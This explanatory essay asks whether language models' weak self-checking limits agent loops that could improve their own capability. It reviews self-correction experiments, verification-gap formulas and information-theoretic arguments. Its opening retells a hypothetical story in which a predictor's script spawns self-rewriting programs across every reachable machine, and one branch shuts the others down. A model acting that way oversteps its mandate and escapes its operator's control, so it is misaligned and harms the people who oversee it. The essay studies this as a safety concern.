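# Does poor self-correction stop language-model agents from raising their own capability?

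## The argument that a predictor run in a loop becomes an optimizer

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next in a passage. By drawing from those probabilities repeatedly, a program can produce an answer, an essay or working software. Described only in this way, the model is a predictor, a system that continues text and isn't assumed to have a goal of its own. AI agents put a predictor inside an agent loop, a program that calls the model repeatedly and feeds its earlier outputs, along with any results they produced, back into later calls.

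AI safety researchers have long worried about goal-directed optimizers, which are processes that reliably select actions or outputs that score higher on some criterion. Such a process can do great damage to whatever the criterion leaves out. A well-known argument holds that running a predictor in a loop can turn it into an optimizer without changing the model itself, even though a predictor alone does not look like one.

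The argument works only if the loop can tell its better outputs from its worse ones, and language models have a poor record of doing this. Experiments since 2023 have found that they struggle to correct their own answers without external feedback, and that trying may lower their accuracy. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) lists this among the field's known problems, but adds that training can teach the skill. External feedback is information about an output that does not come from the model, such as a test result, a proof checker's verdict or a human label. A closed loop receives no external feedback beyond the statement of its task. How much weak self-checking limits a loop depends on which part of the argument it undermines.

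### A request for paperclips

One influential version of the argument is a story in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. In the story, a developer has built a very capable text predictor and has good reasons to think it safe. The model has no goals and keeps no memory between calls. One pass through the network is equivalent to perhaps ten seconds of coherent human thought, and no training step lets the model's ideas accumulate. The model also has no information about the date or the machine it runs on.

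The developer asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model's answer is to buy them online. When the developer asks for a better way, the model returns a shell script, a short program of operating-system commands. The script queries the model for a list of ideas. For each idea, it queries the model again, in a fresh call, for code to carry it out, and then runs the code. Every query opens with the same preamble, which states the purpose and explains how to query the model from within a script, so any program the model returns can call the model too.

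In what Veedrac calls the true ending, the developer reads the script and does not run it. The rest of the story considers what might have happened if the developer had run it. The code might crash. As printed, it very likely would, because the model has no information about how the developer starts it, so the script uses an invented command to call the model. The script also misspells the variable that holds each idea in the line that should pass the idea on. Or the code might partly work and place many orders, some of which fail. In the third continuation, one call produces an idea for running the search better, such as measuring the time left and passing that figure to later calls. To carry out the idea, the next call has to write a new version of the parent program. New versions lead to more such suggestions, and soon a deep tree of programs is running on every machine that can be reached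 using the shell's command history.

Veedrac writes that this growth leaves the underlying model "no smarter than it was before", and that many of the programs are near copies that repeat one another's work. Progress begins when one program starts saving the outputs of the programs below it in a database on disk, and further queries "summarize and critique the context", judging what the search has produced so far. That branch becomes better coordinated than the rest and shuts the others down, keeping a record of their code. All the improvement is in the stored text and programs around the model, while its weights, the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour, stay the same.

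The story is a criticism of an old proposal to avoid the dangers of agents by building a system that only answers questions. In replies to comments on the post, Veedrac described agency as a way of using power, not the source of it. Being an agent doesn't make a dog dangerous, for example. But a system strongly optimized to give good answers is close to dangerous even if it isn't an agent, because a few lines of script can turn it into one. The story deliberately leaves out any optimization loop inside the model, so that readers can't attribute the outcome to a hidden motive. One reader asked how a model with no conception of itself could reason about its place in a larger system. Veedrac answered that the prompt can state that the call is part of a larger computation, and a competent continuation will take that into account whether or not the model believes it.

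One commenter objected that the post reads more like a story than an argument, and that a question-answering system is close to an agent only in the limit of extreme ability. The commenter added that real systems have to think while they act, so it is misleading to picture all the planning as coming first. Veedrac replied that the actions in the story come one step at a time, each depending on what has happened so far, which seems a fair answer to the point about planning. The complaint about storytelling is stronger, because the script itself tries every idea once and compares none of them. Anything resembling optimization enters later, with the database and with critiques that are simply assumed to be good.

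### The argument in five steps

Without the story, the argument runs as follows.

1. A predictor can propose plans. Given a goal, it can continue the text with actions that would help to reach the goal.
2. A loop can try several proposals, compare the results and keep some of them.
3. The comparison is good enough that what the loop keeps is better, on average, than what the model proposed.
4. Gains add up over rounds, because each round starts from what the last one kept.
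5. A process that accumulates gains toward a goal is a goal-directed optimizer, whatever its parts are like.

Steps 1 and 2 need little defence today, because models write plans on request and ordinary software can store and run them. Step 5 is nearly true by definition, but it doesn't specify the goal. A loop selects for whatever its comparison rewards, which may not be what the user asked for. Steps 3 and 4 are claims of fact, and they are the steps that weak self-verification (a model's poor judgement of whether its own output is correct) could undermine.

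If the comparison is no better than chance, the outputs that the loop keeps are no better than those it discards, and step 3 fails. Step 4 can fail even if step 3 holds. A checker that catches the obvious mistakes in one round may be unable to detect the mistakes that remain, and the next round then builds on them. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports something similar. Models that trained on their own judgements mainly became more confident in solution paths they already had. The largest gains came only with a final round of training under an oracle, a judge that always has the correct answer.

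The threat is greatest for a closed loop, where the model has only its own opinion to go on. A loop that runs code and reads the error messages has outside evidence too, as does the loop in Veedrac's story, whose programs act on real machines and real shops. Even so, the model has to do much of the comparing, because an error message can show that a program crashed but not which of two working programs is the more promising way to get paperclips.

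### Three kinds of gain

The word "gains" appears in both steps 3 and 4, and researchers use it for results that differ in what changed and how long the change lasts.

The most modest gain is a better answer from the same weights, obtained with more computation. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, drew fifty answers to each question from seven models on six tasks and submitted the one the model gave the highest probability. This often beat the usual method of taking the most likely next word at each step. More elaborate programs can do better still. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built a system similar in design to the paperclip script. The model writes code that calls a model on pieces of a long document and combines the results. With GPT-5 writing the code and the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the pieces, the score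 on OOLONG, a test that requires using almost every line of a long text, rose from 44 to 56. Neither model's weights changed, so a user who goes back to a single plain call loses the gain.

One round of training on selected outputs puts the gain into the weights. The developer samples many answers, keeps the ones that a checker prefers and trains the model on them, so that a single call comes closer to the quality that used to take fifty calls. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, implies that self-training cannot create information that the model lacks, but Huang and colleagues argue that a model may contain information it cannot easily use. Finding the most probable complete answer to a question is, in the worst case, computationally intractable, while calculating the probability of an answer that is already written out is easy. Training on selected answers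 makes the hard-to-find ones easier to generate by moving probability onto answers that the model already favours, which they call sharpening. It raises accuracy only where the favoured answers tend to be right.

The claim in step 4 is much stronger: improvement continues round after round. Each round has to leave something for the next to build on, either in the weights or, as in the paperclip story, in files that later calls read. Success at the more modest kinds of gain does not establish this claim. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models of four sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, each on its own filtered answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The first rounds helped, but within two or three rounds further filtering could add almost nothing. The possible gain from filtering shrank about as fast for the large models as for the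 small ones.

### Measuring what a checker adds

Song and colleagues also supply the quantity that makes step 3 precise. Let f be the model that generates answers, and let J(f) be the average quality of those answers over a set of questions. Where answers are simply right or wrong, J(f) is the model's accuracy. Let g be the model that checks, which may be the same one. The checker scores every answer, and a rule turns the scores into weights, so that answers with higher scores count for more. Under the simplest rule, filtering, an answer that reaches some threshold counts fully and any other counts for nothing. The generation-verification gap is the rise in average quality that results:

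gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f)

For a single question, the gap equals the covariance between an answer's weight and its true quality, divided by the average weight. The gap is therefore positive exactly when the checker tends to give better answers higher weights, and negative when it tends to give them lower weights. When f and g are the same model, the gap measures how much the model can gain from its own judgement.

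Raw gaps are hard to compare across models. A model that already answers 99% of questions correctly cannot gain more than one point, and its few remaining errors are probably subtle. For this reason Song and colleagues define a relative gap as well, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement on that question and then takes the average:

relative gap = average over questions of (quality after reweighting − quality before) ÷ (best possible quality − quality before)

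The relative gap can be high even when filtering makes no progress on hard questions, because it averages the proportion of errors removed on each question. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on one question and 10% of the time on another, and filtering raises the first figure to 95% but leaves the second unchanged. Filtering has removed half the errors on the first question and none on the second, so the relative gap is a quarter. Average accuracy rises from 50% to 52.5%, which is only a twentieth of the possible improvement.

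The gap also sets a minimum for how much a round of training improves the model. If the trained model reproduces the average quality of the reweighted answers to within an error ε, its quality rises by at least the gap minus ε. A round of self-training therefore has three requirements. The model's answers must vary in quality, so that the checker has better ones to select; the checker must be informative enough to produce a positive gap; and the training must copy the selected answers faithfully. Song and colleagues warn that a rise in test scores after training is weaker evidence than a positive gap. In their own experiments, part of the rise came from models learning the answer format the test required.

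### A single check, worked through

Suppose a model answers 30% of questions correctly, and a checker accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 24 of the 30 right ones and 28 of the 70 wrong ones. So 24 of the 52 accepted answers are right, or 46%. The gap between that and the model's original 30% is 16 points. If all the questions are equally hard, the relative gap is 16 out of a possible 70 points, or 23%.

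More generally, let p be the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

accuracy among accepted answers = ap ÷ (ap + b(1 − p))

A check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a/b, which is 2 in the example, so odds of 30 to 70 become 60 to 70. When the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, a/b is 1 and the odds do not change, however strict the checker is. Accuracy stays at exactly 30% whether it accepts 90% of both kinds or 10% of both, so the computation used for checking does not improve the results. If b exceeds a, checking makes them worse.

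Drawing more answers helps only up to a limit. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed that a checker's false acceptances cap the success rate however many answers are drawn, because drawing again does not make the checker less likely to pass a wrong answer. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derived an exact formula for how success approaches the cap. Suppose that a program draws several answers, submits one of the accepted ones at random, and fails if the checker accepts none. With the example's numbers, it succeeds 24% of the time with one draw, which is less than with no checker, because the checker rejects some right answers. Success rises to 36% with two draws and 45% with five, but it never passes 46%, even though the chance that at least one of ten draws is right is 97%.

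That 97% is too high because it assumes that all questions are equally hard. In Iyengar's data, the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem had that solve rate, ten tries would yield at least one right answer on 96% of them. The solve rates of the individual problems imply only 61%, since the model almost never solved 44 of the 128.

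"Generation-verification gap" has other meanings in this literature. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes several phenomena that go by the name, in factual recall, computation and aesthetic judgement. For a model checking its own answers, it defines the gap as the model's accuracy at verifying minus its accuracy at generating. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of questions with at least one right answer among several draws, minus the success rate after selection. A large gap in this sense is bad, because the model produced right answers that the checker failed to pick out. The table applies the three definitions to the checker in the example and to a useless one, again with 30% of answers right and all questions equally hard.

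| Definition of the gap | Checker accepts 80% of right and 40% of wrong answers | Checker accepts 40% of both |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues: rise in accuracy from filtering | 16 points | 0 points |
| Davidson and colleagues: accuracy at verifying minus accuracy at generating | 36 points | 24 points |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues: at least one right answer in ten draws, minus success after selection | 51 points | 67 points |

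The useless checker still scores 24 points on Davidson and colleagues' definition because it rejects most answers, which is usually correct when most answers are wrong. Only Song and colleagues' definition gives zero when the check adds nothing, so it is the one that fits step 3.

A positive gap in one round is not enough to establish step 4. Suppose the developer trains the example's model on the accepted answers, which raises its accuracy from 30% to 46%, and then repeats the procedure with the same checker. If the checker's errors are independent across rounds and occur at the same rates, each round doubles the odds of a correct answer, and accuracy rises to 63%, 77% and then 87%. If the checker instead always gives the same verdict on the same answer, then after one round of faithful training the model produces only answers that the checker accepts. The next round filters out nothing,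 and accuracy stays at 46% however many rounds follow.

Real checkers fall somewhere between these extremes, and their mistakes probably repeat often. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges, so even a second model often repeats the error. Even in the favourable case, accuracy on a fixed set of questions cannot pass 100%, so a closed loop can keep improving only if it moves to harder questions and its checker can still tell right answers from wrong ones there.

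## The case that a model cannot lift itself by judging its own work

The sceptical view of self-improvement starts from a question that Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*: if a language model can correct an answer, why did it not give the correct answer in the first place? (They are a different group from the Huang, Block and colleagues who studied sharpening.) The same weights produce both the answer and the criticism of it, so any knowledge that would expose a mistake was already there when the model made the mistake. Asking the model to look again adds only a hint that something may be wrong. A model that acts on the hint will change some of its answers, with no better basis for the changes than it had for the original answers.

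Experiments in 2023 and 2024 mostly suggested that language models did not benefit from the fact that recognising a solution is often easier than finding one. Computer scientists have studied many problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, and this difference is the obvious reason to think a model could improve by judging its own work.

### Three prompts and a falling score

Huang and colleagues tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its own answer with no external feedback. They prompted the model for an answer, had it review that answer and report any problems, and then gave it the original question again along with the review. The model could keep its answer or replace it, and it went through at most two rounds of review.

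On 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point on GSM8K, but one round cut its accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 75.8% to 38.1%. The researchers also tried GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, with several wordings of the review prompt. After two rounds, no model scored higher than it had at the start on any test.

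Earlier researchers had reported gains from similar methods, but Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to the use of correct answers to decide when the loop should stop. A loop that stops as soon as an answer is right can't replace a right answer with a wrong one, and on a multiple-choice test even random guessing would then raise the score. With this stopping rule, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7%, whereas without it the score halved. Other gains came from first prompts that left out some of the task's requirements. On a constrained writing task, Madaan and colleagues had reported a rise from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

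The scores fell because the models introduced more errors than they corrected. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. Among the rest, it changed a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. The wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant to the question, so a prompt to look for problems can easily push a model towards one of them.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the arithmetic behind such results. Let A be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision mends, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Then:

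change in accuracy = (1 − A) × r − A × h

Revision raises accuracy only if r/h is greater than A/(1 − A), where A is the accuracy before revision, r is the chance that a review corrects a wrong answer, and h is the chance that it spoils a right one. GPT-4 started at 95.5%, so a review had to be at least 21 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Part of the decline in GPT-4's score therefore reflects an easy test that left few wrong answers to correct. An easy test does not explain GPT-3.5's result on CommonSenseQA, where the threshold was only about 3.

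Comparing the two kinds of change can also test whether a review involves any judgement. Suppose the second pass ignored the first and drew a new answer from the same probabilities. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, its answer would go from right to wrong with probability p(1 − p), and from wrong to right with the same probability. Over many questions the changes would balance and accuracy would stay the same. GPT-3.5's reviews did worse than this, since right-to-wrong changes outnumbered wrong-to-right ones.

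### Puzzles that are easy to check

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, chose problems whose solutions a short program can check without error. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, the player colours each point in a network so that no two connected points match. Blocksworld requires a plan for rearranging stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with misleading names for the actions and objects.

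GPT-4 proposed a solution, and a separate call to GPT-4 judged it. If the judge accepted the solution, the loop stopped. Otherwise, the loop added the criticism to a history of failed attempts and asked again, up to 15 times. For comparison, the researchers replaced the judge with a correct program that reported only whether the solution was right. They also tried discarding the history and repeating the original question until the program accepted an answer, up to 25 times.

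| Problem (100 of each) | One answer | GPT-4 judges its own answers | Program judges, with history | Program judges, up to 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 14% |

Self-checking lowered the score on three of the four problems, while a correct checker raised it on all four. Most of the gain from the correct checker required only enough guesses and a reliable way to recognise a good one, without any criticism. The exception was Blocksworld, where telling GPT-4 the first mistake in each plan raised its score to 87%.

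Stechly and colleagues also measured the judge's errors separately. On graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted 4% of correct colourings (5 of 118) and 7% of incorrect ones (25 of 382), which made its check worse than none. On Blocksworld it accepted 85% of valid plans and 19% of invalid ones, and this was the task where self-checking helped. GPT-4 was also a fairly accurate judge on Game of 24, yet it solved two fewer puzzles there with self-checking. The drop may be chance, but GPT-4's criticisms contained many errors, and the loop fed those criticisms into the next attempt.

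In their view, the ease of checking is a property of algorithms, and there is no reason to expect a model that works by something like approximate retrieval from its training data to share it. Results on Mystery Blocksworld, which changes the names in the puzzle but not its logic, support this argument. GPT-4's rate of rejecting valid plans rose from 15% to 97% with the new names. A model that checked plans by following the rules would not have been so sensitive to the names.

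### Finding an error and fixing it

A successful review has to find the mistake and then repair it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's model PaLM 2 had written for simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically. Human annotators marked the first mistake, if any, in each solution (for one task, a program did most of the marking), and they agreed with one another almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the first mistake or reported that there was none for only 53% of the solutions.

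The researchers then told PaLM 2 where its first mistake was, and the model wrote a different version of that step and continued from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, whereas starting again from a random step corrected between 5% and 22%. In simulations, an error detector with 60% to 70% accuracy was enough for gains to exceed losses on most tasks.

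This result makes the sceptical case more precise. The model lacked information about where it had gone wrong, which external feedback can often supply. But even when told exactly where its mistakes were, PaLM 2 left more than half of its wrong answers uncorrected, and later work has found that models are often weak at repairing errors as well as finding them.

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), Tao, Friedland and colleagues told five models which of their answers to four-option mathematics questions were wrong. A model that ruled out its old answer and guessed among the other three would be right a third of the time. Mistral-Large and Llama-3.1-405B were right only 17% of the time. GPT-4o matched guessing, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 37% and DeepSeek-R1 41%.

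In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave eight small models even more help. They showed each model the correct answers to questions it had failed, asked it to write itself a hint that did not reveal the answer, and then had it try again with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 percentage points, and gains tended to be smaller when hints were longer. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about large ones.

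### Mistakes that a model corrects only in other people's text

Sometimes a model has the knowledge to correct a mistake and fails to use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical mistakes in two places. In one version the mistake was part of the user's message. In the other it was the opening of the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. Some of the mistakes were as plain as stating that one plus one is three. Tsui measured what he called the blind spot:

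blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the mistake in the user's message)

The average for 14 openly available models was 64.5%, so they corrected a mistake in their own reply about a third as often as they corrected the same mistake in the user's message.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Typical collections of example conversations contain almost no cases of a writer stopping to correct an error. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted mistake reduced the blind spot by 89%. The blind spot was small or even negative in reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. A model may therefore fail to give the right answer because its training never taught it to stop and correct an error.

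However, planted mistakes are a poor guide to how much a real loop could gain, because a real loop has to correct its own model's mistakes. Tsui also showed models their own earlier, uncorrected errors as if a user had written them, and the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes moving the review to a fresh session so that the model treats its earlier output as someone else's work. On Tsui's figures, this change alone would leave about nine in ten natural errors in place.

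### What the tests of 2026 found

A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no successful case of self-correction by prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to it, according to *Cross-Context Review*. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, still treated the unreliability of intrinsic self-correction as an established result. Tests of newer models support a narrower claim, because the exception Kamoi and colleagues allowed has become important.

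Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, compared the answers of five recent models before and after the models reviewed them. The clearest gains came on Boolean satisfiability (SAT), where the task is to set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 35% to 65%, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 76% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. For Mistral Large, the review corrected 32.5% of all answers and made 2.1% wrong. Sampling a new answer without review would not produce such an imbalance. SAT is hard to solve but easy to check, like the graph colouring that GPT-4 failed at, so at least some newer models can now carry out this kind of check.

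Results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, were very different. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 11% of its answers from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong. Only 11% were right at first, so the review overturned about three quarters of its correct answers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 10.6% and 9.3%. With gains and losses this close, review looks much more like sampling a new answer than finding mistakes. Stav and colleagues also asked language models to rate how easy the answers were to check in each part of a varied reasoning benchmark. Parts rated easier to check tended to gain more from review (a correlation of 0.65).

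This study compares a single attempt with a procedure that uses two or three model calls, but it does not test other uses of the same computation, such as drawing several answers and taking the most common. Some of the gain may come from the extra computation rather than from any judgement of the first answer.

Zhang's much larger comparison, of 29 openly available models on three tests, is less favourable. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test. Losses were most common on yes-or-no reading questions, where 20 of 28 models got worse. Some gains were large. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17% to 43% on GSM8K, though revision also made 19% of its right answers wrong. Its first score was far below the model's usual result on the test, so a weak first prompt may explain part of the rise, as it did in the earlier work that Huang and colleagues re-examined. Phi-4-reasoning-plus,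 a reasoning model run with a tight limit on the length of its reasoning, corrected 27 answers on GSM8K and made 31 right ones wrong.

Zhang also trained a separate program to decide, from features of the first answer, whether to revise it. Revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the reading questions from 81% to 72%, but revising selectively raised it to 86%. But the program was trained using correct answers, so this gain depended on external feedback.

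Tao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about mathematics questions. For four of their five main models, a second pass was statistically indistinguishable from a fresh attempt, and the fifth got slightly worse. All five got worse on a task of guessing the rating that accompanied a film review. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 followed the same pattern. The five models changed wrong mathematics answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, which Tao and colleagues interpret as a sign that models detect their errors. But drawing a fresh answer would have a similar effect, because a model's wrong answers tend to be on questions where it spreads its probability over several options.

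Greater ability does not clearly solve the problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports Li's finding that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger models do, perhaps because the errors that remain in strong models are harder to see. Stav and colleagues suggest that the small gains of strong models may also arise because these models already correct themselves while they reason. If so, the opening question has less force, because a model that catches its mistakes before it finishes does give the right answer first. The sceptic's doubt then applies to what another round of review could add.

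### The argument from information

A more general argument would, if sound, rule out learning in a closed loop however good the model became at checking. Its premises are these:

1. Everything a model has about the world came from its training data and from the statement of its task.
2. The model computes its outputs from this material, together with random draws that have no connection to the facts in question.
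3. Processing a body of information cannot add to what it contains about the outside world.
4. In a closed loop, judging outputs, selecting among them and training on them are all further processing of the same material.
5. Learning means gaining information about the world.

It follows that a closed loop cannot learn. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a formal version of the third premise. Let M be some unknown mechanism in the world, D the learner's observations, B its background information and Y whatever it produces from them. The data-processing inequality then states:

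I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D, B)

Here I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The theorem holds however long or sophisticated the processing is.

Zenil and colleagues add a result about training. Suppose that a new model R learns to imitate the outputs of an old model Q. Its expected loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is:

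expected loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The first term is the entropy of the old model's outputs, which the new model cannot change. The second measures how much the two models differ, and it reaches its minimum of zero when R equals Q. The best possible new model is therefore an exact copy of the old one. With a finite number of samples, the copy is imperfect, and each generation loses some variety on average.

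This result does not directly cover a loop that filters its outputs, because the student then imitates only the selected outputs. Zenil and colleagues reply that something must do the selecting. If the same model proposes and judges the answers, a rising score may only mean that its answers match its own judgments more often.

Zenil and colleagues reach a narrower conclusion than the slogan that a closed loop cannot learn. They describe some earlier formulations of the argument as too strong, and they show that a loop may need surprisingly little outside correction. In their simplest model, each round mixes some outside data into the training material. If the outside share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it shrinks towards zero, but the model's initial error still eventually disappears. If the share shrinks faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the initial error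 never goes away. The error disappears only if the sum of the outside shares grows without limit. The correction does not have to come from people. Zenil and colleagues do not count a chess program that plays against itself as a closed loop, because the rules decide who wins, and they treat a theorem prover with a proof checker similarly.

### What computation can add

The fifth premise is the weak one. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the example of AlphaZero in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. This game-playing program started with the rules and no human games, and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. The rules already determine the best move in every position, so by the standard measures its training produced almost no information. Yet the trained network can play at a level that someone who has only read the rules cannot. Similarly, mathematicians prove new theorems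 from axioms they already had.

The standard measures give this odd result because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who can already work out every consequence of the rules. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for observers with limited computing power, which they call epiplexity. It is the amount of structure in the data that such an observer can learn, and the rest looks random to that observer. Formally, it is the information in the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within a fixed computing budget. One rough way to estimate it is to train a neural network on the data and measure the area between its loss curve and its final loss.

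Unlike the standard measures, epiplexity can grow through computation alone. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules determine which cells of a grid live or die at each step. An observer with unlimited computing power could just run the rules, but one with limited power does better to learn about the moving shapes that emerge, which the rules don't describe.

Zenil and colleagues accept much of this, but they express it in their own terms. Suppose a prize is in one of eight closed boxes. Together the boxes contain three bits of information about where it is, enough to identify one box in eight. A learner with no time to look has none of those bits. A learner with time to open four boxes gets two bits on average, because half the time it finds the prize and gains all three bits, and half the time it narrows the search to the other four boxes and gains one. More computation makes more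 of the information accessible but doesn't increase the total.

Both sides accept the theorem and agree that thinking can be productive. But epiplexity does not provide a way to tell good results from bad ones. Finzi and colleagues note that it measures how much structure a model absorbs, whether or not that structure is relevant to a given task. A model trained on its own mistaken proofs could absorb a great deal of structure from them even though they are wrong. AlphaZero avoided the equivalent problem because an ordinary program applied the rules of the game and determined the winner without error.

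The same example shows a limit of the information argument. A proof checker's verdict follows entirely from the axioms and the proof, so in the standard sense it adds no information that the loop lacked. The verdict is useful because it is reliable. In mathematics, then, a lack of information cannot explain why a model's own opinion is worse than the checker's verdict. The sceptic has to rely on the evidence that models are poor judges, and the SAT results show that this evidence does not hold for every task.

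Tao and colleagues nevertheless use the information argument to explain why models failed to improve on a second pass. The results from their own human participants count against this explanation. Under the same conditions, and without new information, people's average accuracy on the mathematics questions rose from 83% to 88%, and their average error in guessing film ratings fell by 18%. The questions evidently contained information that people had not used on their first attempt, and no theorem prevents a model from making the same kind of improvement.

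The information argument is decisive for facts that can't be worked out from the training data or the task, such as today's price of paperclips, the effect of an untested drug, or which of two theories is true when both fit all existing observations. A model in a closed loop might design the right experiment, but it cannot get the result. The reply applies to tasks whose answers follow from what the model already has, including mathematics, board games, planning under known rules and much of programming.

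Many practical tasks need both careful checking and knowledge that checking can't supply. In Veedrac's paperclip story, carefully rereading the script could have caught the misspelled variable but could not have supplied the real command for calling the model.

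## The case that checking improves with scale and training

On tasks whose answers follow from information a model already has, the sceptical case depends on models being poor at judging their own work. Most of the evidence for this comes from models that had not been specifically trained to check and gave a single verdict in reply to a short prompt. Optimists expect verdicts to improve as models grow, and as developers design more careful checking procedures and train models to check. A self-improvement loop can start with a weak checker. If the checker accepts right answers even slightly more often than wrong ones, repeated checks can strengthen the signal, and training can then build the stronger check into the model.

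### What grows with scale

In December 2024, Song and colleagues measured self-checking across model sizes. They used base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Base models have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. In one of the more dependable methods, the model wrote a brief justification and then scored the answer out of ten. The researchers kept the answers that reached a pass mark and measured how much accuracy rose.

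The table gives their results for Qwen-1.5 on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, with a pass mark of eight. The last column is the rise in accuracy divided by the model's original error rate.

| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Gap | Relative gap | Share of all errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 points | −0.1% | 0% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 points | 3.1% | 1% |
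| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 points | 6.9% | 4% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 points | 5.5% | 4% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 points | 8.0% | 5% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 points | 8.4% | 6% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 points | 15.0% | 10% |

The raw gap stays near two points from 4 billion parameters upward, but larger models generally remove a larger share of their own mistakes on these problems. The relative gap, which averages the proportion of errors removed on each question, rises with size apart from a dip at 7 billion. It also rises in the other five model families. Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows linearly with the logarithm of pretraining computation, so that each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. The last column also rises, though it is lower than the relative gap because filtering works best on questions that the model usually gets right.

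The smallest models gained almost nothing. Qwen-2 with half a billion parameters solved 26% of the problems, but its written judgements raised accuracy by less than a point. A quicker method, which uses the probability the model assigns to the word "Correct", raised its accuracy by 4.6 points under one filtering rule and lowered it by 6.6 under another.

The trend is less certain for models that have had further training, which are the ones people use. Song and colleagues tested three families of these and found the trend in only one, which contained just three models. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) also found no simple relation between parameter count and reliable self-verification. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was better at judging its own answers than one with 1.5 billion, but an 8-billion-parameter model from another family was less reliable than the 7-billion-parameter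 Qwen model.

Song and colleagues also had models of different sizes check one another. The gap grew with the size of the checker but shrank with the size of the generator, because a better model's mistakes are harder to detect. When one model does both jobs, making it larger therefore has opposing effects on the gap. The effect of better checking was stronger in these tests, but that may not hold for later, stronger models.

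### Puzzles, trivia and repeated training

Some of the best evidence for the optimistic view comes from Sudoku, which, like graph colouring, is hard to solve in its general form but easy to check. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 four-by-four puzzles. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers by its own judgement raised this to 25.8%. Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters went from 1.7% to 7.2%. No model below 70 billion parameters gained as much as one percentage point. Larger models can thus have an ability to check that smaller ones lack, which may be why some recent models can review their answers to logic problems when GPT-4 could not.

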